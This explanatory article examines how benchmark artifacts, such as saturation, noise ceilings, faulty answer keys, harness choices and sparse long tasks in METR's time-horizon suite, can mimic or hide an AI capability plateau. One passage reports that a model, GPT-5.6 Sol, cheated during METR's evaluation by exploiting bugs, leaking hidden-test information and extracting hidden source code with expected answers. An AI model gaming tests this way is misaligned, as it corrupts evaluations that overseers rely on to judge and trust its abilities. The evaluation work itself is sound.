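# How to tell a real AI capability plateau from a measurement artifact

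## What a plateau claim says and where measurement can mislead

A plateau claim is a claim that some ability of AI models has stopped growing, or is growing clearly more slowly than before. The evidence usually comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Scores may go flat over time because the models have stopped improving, or because of the test itself or the way people ran it. In the second case, the plateau is a measurement artifact.

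Such readings have had consequences before. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a speech benchmark that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in 1987 helped bring on an "AI winter", which ended in 2012 with a strong result on the image benchmark ImageNet.

Two Stanford assessments from 2026 describe AI progress differently. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that capabilities are advancing quickly and that the ability to measure them is lagging behind. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, another Stanford panel wrote in November that the main advances of the past five years came from using ever more compute and data, and that this method is running short of new high-quality data and has become too expensive. The two findings are compatible because the panel was describing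 what goes into models, while the Index was describing what models can do.

### How a score becomes a point on a chart

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Post-training is everything after that, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and shapes how the model uses what it learned. A reasoning model is trained to work through long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

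Testing the finished model is fairly simple on some benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions with four options each. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* notes that experts tried one another's questions to make sure, for example, that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. An evaluator puts each question into a prompt and sends it to the model, a short program extracts the chosen letter from the reply, and the score is the share of correct letters. The software around the model during a test (prompts, tools, context handling, retries) is called the harness. It has to do much more on a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, where the model repairs real software. The harness then supplies tools and a place to run code, and a suite of automatic tests grades the result.

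A progress chart plots the frontier score, which is the best score any model has reached so far, against release date. Because this score changes only when a model sets a new record, the line can never fall and is always flat between records.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports scores on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge. OpenAI's models went from 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) to 86.4% (GPT-4, 2023), then to 88.7% (GPT-4o, 2024) and 90.2% (GPT-4.1, 2025). Scores rose by more than 40 points in the first three years and by less than 4 in the next two. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no honest solver could get much beyond 93% (the test's noise ceiling). The apparent plateau could therefore occur even if the models' capabilities kept improving.

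A single benchmark therefore distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability. Below that range, a bad model and a terrible one both score zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks. Its approach underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to give each model a single score. The approach adapts item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from which questions each test-taker answered correctly. The ECI treats whole benchmarks as the questions, and estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the models' overall scores.

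### The five parts of a plateau claim

A claim that AI progress has stalled can be checked only if it specifies a capability, a scale, a period, a set of models and the rate of growth to expect if nothing has slowed.

The capability comes first in a plateau claim because different measures of "progress" can diverge. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. But in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, the ECI at a fixed perplexity rises about 52% as fast as the ECI at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35 to 75%). If this also holds for the big labs' closed models, which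 Ivanov is not sure of, the ECI could keep rising at about half speed even if pretraining stopped improving entirely.

The same results can flatten on one scale and form a straight line on another. Raising a success rate from 90% to 95% adds five points but halves the failure rate. Some analysts therefore plot log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

Whether there is a plateau can depend on the period chosen. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.19 on the index in March 2023 and the next record-holder, Claude 3 Opus, at 126.51 at the end of February 2024, a gain of a third of a point in almost a year. Ten months later the frontier stood at 142.67, so there is no plateau over 2023 to 2024 as a whole. Even the flat year is doubtful, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.78 to 130.06, and the true rise could have been several points.

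The choice of models can change the answer just as easily. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. He also says that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with other companies. A company's trend can steepen while it catches up with the leaders and flatten once it has joined them, even if the pace of progress at the frontier stays the same.

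The fifth part, which people most often leave out, is the expected rate. A full claim might be that the ECI frontier rose about 14 points a year after September 2024, but rose less than seven points in the twelve months from June 2026. This claim is useful because it could turn out to be false. The AI100 panel's warning about data and cost includes none of the five parts, so it isn't a plateau claim, though the headline about scaling "running out of road" suggests that it is.

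### True progress and measured progress

Ability may keep growing or slow down, and scores may rise or stay flat in either case. The examples in the table are invented.

| True progress | Measured progress | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | Rising | Scores on a mathematics test go from 40% to 60% in a year, and models show the same gain on competition problems that appeared afterwards. |
| Continuing | Flat | Scores on a translation test stay at 92% because the answer key is wrong for the remaining 8%. Professional translators find fewer mistakes in each new model's work. |
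| Slowed | Rising | Scores on a programming test climb ten points a year because developers train on near-copies of its tasks. On unfamiliar code the models do no better than last year's. |
| Slowed | Flat | Scores on a legal test stay at 55%. The key is sound, the harness has not changed, and a new set of questions gives the same result. |

The flat lines in the second and fourth rows may look identical, but the strength of each as evidence depends on how often it would appear without a slowdown. Suppose that nine in ten real slowdowns would produce a flat line, and that on a worn-out test, eight in ten cases of continuing progress would too. A flat line then multiplies the odds of a slowdown by only 9/8. On a test with plenty of room for higher scores and an accurate answer key, continuing progress might produce a flat line only one time in ten, so a flat line would multiply the odds by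 nine. Checking the measurement is a way to get from the first situation to the second.

### One score, followed from the model to the fitted line

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports the model's results on GPQA Diamond under varying conditions. Seven stages lie between the model's ability and a trend line, and each can go wrong in its own way and has its own check.

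A score overstates ability if the training data contained the test's questions or answers, which is called contamination. Benchmark-targeted training has the same effect, because it raises scores on a particular test or its format more than it raises general ability. Scores can also understate ability. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading* includes the case where evaluators test a system before later post-training improves it.

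With different prompts and sampling temperatures (the setting that controls how random the replies are), gpt-oss-120b's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference. For a model that answers 77% of 198 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 6 points either way.

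The company that runs the model for the evaluator can distort scores even more. One provider, reached through an intermediary service, did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss-120b should reason, so all three reasoning levels performed the same. A chart of score against reasoning effort would have shown a false plateau. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

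Epoch AI also found that providers serve new models noticeably worse than established ones, with bugs that they fix over time. Evaluators want their results on release day, so these bugs lower the newest score on the chart, which is where people look for a plateau. Evaluators can hold some of the other conditions fixed. Epoch AI, for example, runs every model at its default temperature with an empty system prompt.

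*A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that responds only within a certain range of ability. Outside that range, the questions are all too easy or all too hard. If a benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this saturation when the scores are near the ceiling and stagnation when they are well below it.

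**Grading.** A grading program that looks for an answer letter may miss a correct answer in an unusual format. Human graders cause a subtler problem because their standards change over time. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes grew by 1.71 percentage points per month. Models overall improved a great deal between May 2023 and August 2024, but the total share of such votes went from 19.4% to 20.6% because users' rising demands offset the improvement. This is a real example of the case in the second row of the table.

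Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options. Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the answer key before adding them to its index. The rescaled score is (s − c) / (m − c), where s is the raw score, c is the score from guessing and m is the highest possible score. With m at 100%, a raw score of 77% on GPQA Diamond becomes 69%. If a model has several results on one benchmark under different settings, the index uses the highest. This captures the upper end of what the model can do, but it may also inflate the scores of models that evaluators have run many times.

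**Date.** The date for gpt-oss-120b is clearly 5 August 2025, but dating a model is not always this easy. For example, Epoch AI's table lists the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo under 25 January 2024. Scores can also become outdated. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* warns of stale baselines, where someone compares a new model's result with results from before the benchmark changed.

gpt-oss-120b has an ECI of 140.69. Its score does not affect the line fitted to frontier models, because OpenAI's o3-pro had reached 147.51 two months earlier. Only 13 models have made up the frontier since September 2024, so the latest ones have a large effect on the line.

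METR's chart of time horizons has the same weakness. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice the previous record, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task in the test suite might have changed the estimate to eight hours or 20. Lee concludes that nobody can say whether the apparent acceleration was real, and a plateau at the end of such a chart would call for the same caution.

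### Level and rate

Most confusion in this debate comes from mixing up how good models are at a given date (the level) with how fast they are improving (the rate). If ability follows a straight line, A(t) = a + rt, a one-off jump changes a but not r, whereas a slowdown is a fall in r.

Reasoning models brought both an initial jump in scores and a faster rate of improvement, and the index allows us to roughly separate the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.00 in June 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.64 twelve weeks later. That gap of 6.6 points is about a year of progress at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for non-reasoning models. If the frontier had continued from o1-mini at that rate, it would have reached about 147 in June 2026. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the reasoning era, it would have reached about 161. The actual figure was 162.48, for Claude Fable 5, so the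 faster rate had by then added more than twice as much as the initial jump.

If the slope fell back from 14 points a year to 6, progress would slow by more than half, but a new model would still set a record every few months, and its makers could truthfully call it their best yet. New records are therefore compatible with a slowdown. One disappointing release isn't enough to establish a slowdown, because a model 3 points below a trend of 14 points a year is about eleven weeks late.

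In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. The horizons did not get that long, and he found no very large jump that year. But they were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so people who expected a large jump could be disappointed even though growth had sped up.

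Naam makes one claim about level and one about rate, and they need separate answers. His claim about level is that AI models succeed 80% of the time only on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (he adjusted the OpenAI figure himself). Time horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap may arise because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. In any case, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take less than two years at the 2025 pace, and a constant gap of any size does not change the rate of progress.

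His claim about rate is that the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is directly relevant to whether growth slowed, but it rests on a few months of data from one company, which revised its method between its first and second releases of the data. It also uses forecasts as the baseline, and growth can fall well short of a forecast while still being as fast as it was the year before.

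## Checking whether the test can still register improvement

A benchmark registers improvement only within a limited range of ability, so anyone who claims a plateau has to show that the models were still within that range when their scores flattened.

### How closely the best models bunch together

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure this across many benchmarks. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 developer reports from January 2022 to November 2025 and kept the text-based ones that had been used repeatedly and had a clear scoring rule and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. The final 60 range in age from one month to nine and a half years.

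For each benchmark they compare the best model with the fifth best. Let s₁ and s₅ be the two scores as fractions and m the number of questions. The standard error of the gap between the scores is

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

and the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

R is the gap divided by its standard error. If the five best models' scores differ only within the noise, R is near 0 and S is near 1. As the gap widens, S drops to 0.37 at R = 1 and 0.02 at R = 2. Akhtar and colleagues label values of 0.9 and above "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low" and anything smaller "very low".

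Suppose that the best model scores 90% on a test of 500 questions and the fifth best scores 87%. The paper sets m to the square root of the number of questions, about 22.4, instead of 500. It does this because the benchmarks in its sample range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and the usual formula would have given the largest ones tiny standard errors. With m at 22.4, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points, R is 0.31 and S is 0.91, which is "very high". With m at 500 and the same scores, the standard error is 2.0 points, R is 1.49 and S is 0.11, which is "low".

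The "low" label doesn't mean that the best model is demonstrably better, either. A gap must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 95% level, and 1.49 falls short.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their settings matter by changing them one at a time, with n as the actual number of questions:

| Change | Rank correlation with the original results | Benchmarks that keep their label |
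|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| m = 1 instead of √n | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| m = n instead of √n | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Using the full number of questions barely changes the order of the benchmarks, but only 11 of the 60 keep their label. Most of the others move to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore reasonable for judging which of two tests has less room left, but much less reliable for counting how many have none.

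That matters for the paper's main result, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. A larger m always lowers S when the scores differ, so using the full number of questions could only lower the count of 29 or leave it unchanged.

Akhtar and colleagues also used a regression to find which properties of a benchmark are associated with saturation. Of the properties they included, such as age, number of questions, format, language and popularity, the first two had the most consistent effects. Age alone has a modest effect. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% are saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend across age groups is not statistically significant. A new test may therefore also have little room left to register improvement.

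The effect of test size follows partly from the formula for S. If the same scores of 90% and 87% came from 5,000 questions, S would be 0.73 instead of 0.91, because more questions shrink the standard error. Larger tests separate models better, so the advice to build them is sound. But the correlation doesn't show that large tests take longer to saturate for any other reason.

Keeping the questions secret is a common precaution, but Akhtar and colleagues list it in their conference slides among the things that do not prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, however, so the data could easily have missed even a large benefit. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of the four private tests were saturated, and the private group would then look no better than the public one.

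For plateau claims, the index's largest gap is that its formula doesn't measure how far scores are from a ceiling. The paper uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. If the two scores on the 500 questions were 50% and 47% instead of 90% and 87%, S would rise to 0.96, even though half the test remained unsolved. That would be stagnation, which the index alone cannot distinguish from saturation. Telling the two apart requires comparing the scores themselves with the highest score an error-free solver could get.

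Saturation and stagnation call for different conclusions. Saturation explains a flat line without any slowdown in progress. Stagnation might reflect a real limit of current models, too much noise, or questions that don't capture the improvements developers are making. It can also end suddenly. The slides cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where models clustered well below the ceiling until a breakthrough separated them again.

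The index is also a poor match for plateau claims because it compares models on a single date, while a plateau claim compares scores across dates. If five companies release models that all score 60%, and the best score a year earlier was 40%, S is 1 even though the test has registered 20 points of progress. Judging a plateau claim requires measuring the gap between this year's best score and last year's.

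### A suite that runs out of long tasks

In practice, the length of the tasks in a suite limits the time horizons it can measure, although time horizons were meant to avoid a ceiling because there is no longest possible task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The suite has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its quality checks. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

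ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the log-odds of success. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The suite needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon h to estimate it precisely. Successes on shorter tasks show that h can't be much lower, and failures on longer tasks show that it can't be much higher. If a model solves almost everything, few failures limit the estimate from above. The fitted curve then reaches 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, at a point that depends mostly on its slope.

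The suite has always had few long tasks. Of the original 170, according to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, 66 take a person 30 seconds or less, 97 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are research tasks of at least eight hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14.

With only 31 tasks, even a doubling of a model's horizon is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose, for simplicity, that every task takes 16 hours and that b is 0.8. The curve then predicts that a model with a 12-hour horizon solves about 14 tasks, a model with a 24-hour horizon 18, and a model with a 48-hour horizon 22. Each doubling adds only about four tasks, while chance alone moves the count by about three in either direction.

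Narrowing the estimate much would require different tasks rather than more runs of the same ones. METR says that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. When a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on a task, a sixth run adds little information to the first.

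Lee reports that the hardest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours and that METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it.

### What happened to the estimates in 2026

The limit was already visible in February, when METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The previous record was about six hours, held by GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. Had horizons kept doubling every four months, the new record would have been about 8.5 hours, so the 12-hour estimate suggested acceleration. But the interval was wide enough to also include steady growth (8.5 hours), no progress since GPT-5.2 (six hours), and an elevenfold jump (66 hours).

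The interval was also lopsided, with its lower end 2.4 times below the estimate and its upper end 5.5 times above, as one would expect when a suite has many tasks the model can do and few it can't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated".

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. METR's March note on the impact of modelling assumptions puts the effect at up to 20% for recent models. This probably explains why Joel Becker of METR mentioned a 14.5-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 to Lee, while Lee's article gives 12 hours. Regularisation has the most influence where data are scarcest, which here is at the longest horizons. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut removes five or six weeks of progress. Someone who compared new estimates with old uncorrected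 ones could have mistaken that cut for a slowdown.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Plotting a lower bound like this as an exact value can create a false plateau. METR added Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview eleven weeks apart, and a horizon that doubles every four months would grow from 12 hours to about 19 in that time. Plotting "at least 16" as 16 therefore puts the point below the trend. If later models with horizons of 30 and 60 hours were also plotted at 16, the line would be flat even though horizons were still growing.

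A stretch without new records may also mean only that nobody has measured the models that might have set them. METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and sometimes skips releases. Its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

METR (2026) had a different problem in June when it started to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon. It found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted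 hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR says that the measurement depends heavily on how it detects and treats these attempts, and it did not consider the resulting figures robust. An invented example shows why the scoring rule matters so much. Suppose that a model solves 14 of the 31 long tasks honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 11, and that the tasks again take 16 hours each with b at 0.8. The horizon comes out as follows:

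| Treatment of the six cheating runs | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45% | about 13 hours |
| Leave them out | 56% | about 22 hours |
| Count them as successes | 65% | about 34 hours |

The highest value is 2.7 times the lowest, which equals nearly six months of progress if the value doubles every four months. Depending on the rule for counting cheating, the same runs could support a slowdown, steady growth or an acceleration, and because each rule has a drawback, nobody can tell which is right. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out changes the mix of tasks, since models may cheat more often on the hard ones.

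By September METR was relying on a different kind of evidence. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) used five tasks over ten business days to test whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. The tasks included a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. A judgement about acceleration can be useful for safety, but it doesn't add a comparable point to the old curve.

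METR then published a larger update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from METR's evaluations of public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says the new suite contains more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. It also says some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Anyone who had interpreted the lower bounds and missing values since May as a plateau would have been wrong about those capabilities.

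Adding new tasks makes old and new results harder to compare, because they come from different suites. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new tasks, and each model's value changed somewhat. Without these new estimates, readers could have mistaken the effect of the new tasks for a change in the models.

Longer tasks alone won't answer Witkin's objection, which concerns the human times. METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks while holding the human times fixed, so the intervals leave out any error in those times. For the 97 tasks in the middle of the original suite, METR had 286 successful human attempts, about three per task. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the paid testers on problems from METR's code. Witkin argues that familiarity may save much more time on long tasks than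 on short ones, in which case the true growth curve would be shallower.

He is right that such an error would change the growth rate. If true task length rose only as the 0.8 power of METR's figure, a doubling time of four months would really be five. But growth would still be exponential, so this doesn't support his wider conclusion that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark. To hide a plateau or create a false one, the error would have to change suddenly at the task lengths the newest models have reached. That is possible, because human times are hardest to get for tasks of those lengths.

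### Signs that a test is out of room

On an ordinary benchmark, the most informative sign is the number of questions on which two models get different results. The models in the earlier example scored 90% and 87% on 500 questions, or 450 and 435 correct answers. Suppose that only the better model solved 20 of the questions and only the other solved 5. Questions that both models solve or both fail don't show which is better, so the comparison is 20 against 5. The standard error of the gap is then about 1 percentage point, half what the earlier formula gives, because that formula treats the scores as if each model had answered a separate set of questions. The 3-point gap is therefore about three standard errors, so the test can still distinguish the models.

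If the split were 3 against 2, there would be almost nothing left to measure, however many questions the test has. At that point, the questions that every model fails are worth checking. Some may be very hard, so a future model could still answer them correctly, and others may have the wrong answer in the key.

It also helps to compare the same models on harder questions in the same subject. If this year's models clearly beat last year's on those questions but tie with them on the old benchmark, the old benchmark can probably no longer register improvement. If they tie on the harder questions too, and score well below the ceiling there, a slowdown becomes more plausible. Developers' choices about which benchmarks to report are weaker evidence. Lee notes that AI companies have stopped reporting scores on MMLU, presumably because the scores no longer rise.

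The signs are different for time horizons, which don't bunch up below 100% as percentage scores do. The interval around the estimate stretches upward with each new model, and adding or removing a single task moves the estimate by hours. Eventually the evaluator can give only a lower bound, or a number that depends on how a few doubtful runs are treated. All of these signs appeared on METR's chart between February and June 2026.

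A test can also be too hard to register improvement. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. That result clearly shows the models' level of ability at the time. But if later models also produce no useful evaluations, that will not show that progress has stopped, because designs could improve a great deal before the first one becomes useful. Grading each design on a scale would reveal improvement that a count of useful designs would miss.

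When a model's 50% time horizon is near the suite's limit, its horizon can also be measured at a higher success rate. At 80% success the log-odds are 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h × exp(−1.39/b). With b at 0.8, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours, and the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. METR finds very similar trends at the two success rates, so the 80% horizon can still track growth after the 50% horizon has become unreliable. At 99%, though, a few broken tasks would distort the result. If the 80% horizon stops rising while it is still well inside the suite's range, a shortage of long tasks is no longer a good explanation for the plateau.

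## Estimating how high an error-free solver could score

Most benchmarks contain some wrong answer keys or broken questions, so even a solver who never made a mistake would score below 100%. On these benchmarks, a model that scores 90% has less than ten points left to gain. Telling saturation from stagnation requires estimating the error-free solver's expected score, called the noise ceiling.

### From faulty questions to a ceiling

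Let e be the share of questions with a fault that can cost a right answer its point, and let g be the share of those questions on which a perfect solver gets the point anyway. The solver gets every other question right, so the ceiling is

C = (1 − e) + e × g

g depends on the fault. If the right answer is clearly C but the key lists B, a perfect solver always picks C, and g is zero. If the question leaves out necessary information, even a perfect solver has to guess, and with four options g is 25%. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so the ceiling would be 93.5% if all the errors were of the first kind and 95.1% if all were of the second.

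GPT-4.1 scored only 3.8 points higher on MMLU than GPT-4 had two years earlier. If an error-free solver would score 93.5%, that gain cut the remaining distance to the ceiling by more than half, from 7.1 points to 3.3. If the ceiling is 95.1%, it cut the distance by 44%, from 8.7 points to 4.9.

Other faults let wrong answers through, for example when a question is easy to guess. A perfect solver gains nothing from these, so the ceiling stays where it is, but weaker models score too high. Suppose that a share f of the questions accepts any answer, that g is zero, and that a model can truly solve a share p of the questions. Its score is then

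s = (1 − e) × p + f × (1 − p)

With e at 10% and f at 5%, a model that improves from p = 80% to p = 90% sees its measured score rise from 73% to 81.5%, so ten points of true progress appear as 8.5. Code benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified can have both problems, because their automatic tests may be too strict or too loose.

### Why auditing the failures is not enough

Auditors often start with the questions that models got wrong, since most of the faults turn up there. The error rate among those questions is much higher than the rate for the whole test. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys and that a model solves 94% of the other 950. It fails 57 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so 47% of its failures come from wrong keys. Using 47% as the error rate for the whole test would put the ceiling at 53% instead of 95%. For a model that solves 99% of the sound questions,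 the share rises to 84% on the same test.

Checking the failures does show how much of a model's shortfall is its own fault. It misses wrong keys on questions that the model passed, however. A model can share the key-writer's mistake, and a perfect solver would lose the point there. To estimate the ceiling, auditors need a random sample of the whole test, or samples of both groups that they weight by size:

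e = (share failed × error rate among failed) + (share passed × error rate among passed)

If 1% of a sample of the passed questions in the example also had wrong answer keys, e would rise from 5% to 5.9%.

The random sample has to be fairly large. If 10 questions in a sample of 200 are faulty, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%. The ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 92% to 98%, a range too wide to show whether a model scoring 91% is near the ceiling.

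### Cleaning up fifteen older benchmarks

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined fifteen older benchmarks, from single-step arithmetic to reading comprehension. Many people considered such tests saturated and blamed the remaining failures on bad labels. The team took random subsets of the larger benchmarks, gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise broken. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a model should be able to score 100%.

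The results for three of them differ widely:

| Benchmark | Faulty questions found | Average errors per model before cleaning | Average errors after cleaning | Share of errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 30 of 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 of 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 5 of 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

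On SVAMP, most of the apparent failures were not real model errors, and OpenAI's o1 at its high reasoning setting made no mistakes on the 273 remaining questions. A plateau on SVAMP would therefore have meant that the best models had reached the score of an error-free solver. On Winograd, however, nine in ten failures were real model errors.

Most failures were also real on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions, where faults explained only 5% of the errors. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 21 of the 268 cleaned questions, and o1 at its high setting failed one. Anyone who had dismissed those 21 failures as label noise would have wrongly expected no improvement, because reasoning models soon eliminated nearly all of them.

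Some of the real failures followed a pattern. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to work out how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 pupils. It correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

In the GSM8K results, 9% of the questions were faulty (the paper's introduction gives 5%, but its counts come to 9%), so a g of zero would put the ceiling at 91%. Yet the average model scored 96.6% before the cleaning. Cleaning removed only about five errors per model, so the models must have been getting the point on roughly 22 of the 27 faulty questions. They may have guessed what the writer meant, or seen the answers in training. If a perfect solver did as well on those questions, g would be about 80% and the ceiling about 98%. Counting faulty questions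 without checking how often capable solvers get the point anyway can therefore make a test seem to have no room left for improvement when it does.

The counts in the table are minimums, because the team did not inspect questions that every model passed. MMLU-Redux, a 2024 project in which 14 experts re-examined part of MMLU, provides an outside check on the mathematics questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports that MMLU-Redux found errors substantial enough to change the ranking of models. The two audits shared 100 questions and agreed on 99. On the other question, an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

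### FrontierMath before and after correction

Agreement is harder to reach when few people can check the answers. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. When it came out, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

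The early estimate was far too low even though it came from a random sample, possibly because the collection was still unfinished. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI completed the main set in February 2025 and the hardest tier that June, so the sample could not represent problems added later. The reviewers may also have missed faults in the problems they checked, which random sampling can't correct.

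The old version of FrontierMath may have had a low ceiling. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, the main set, and 38% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. If all 128 had errors that caused right answers to be marked wrong, the ceiling was 57%. If only a third of all 300 problems had such errors, it was about 67%. If scores had then stopped at 55%, progress would have seemed to stall with almost half the test unsolved, even though the best models might have been close to the ceiling.

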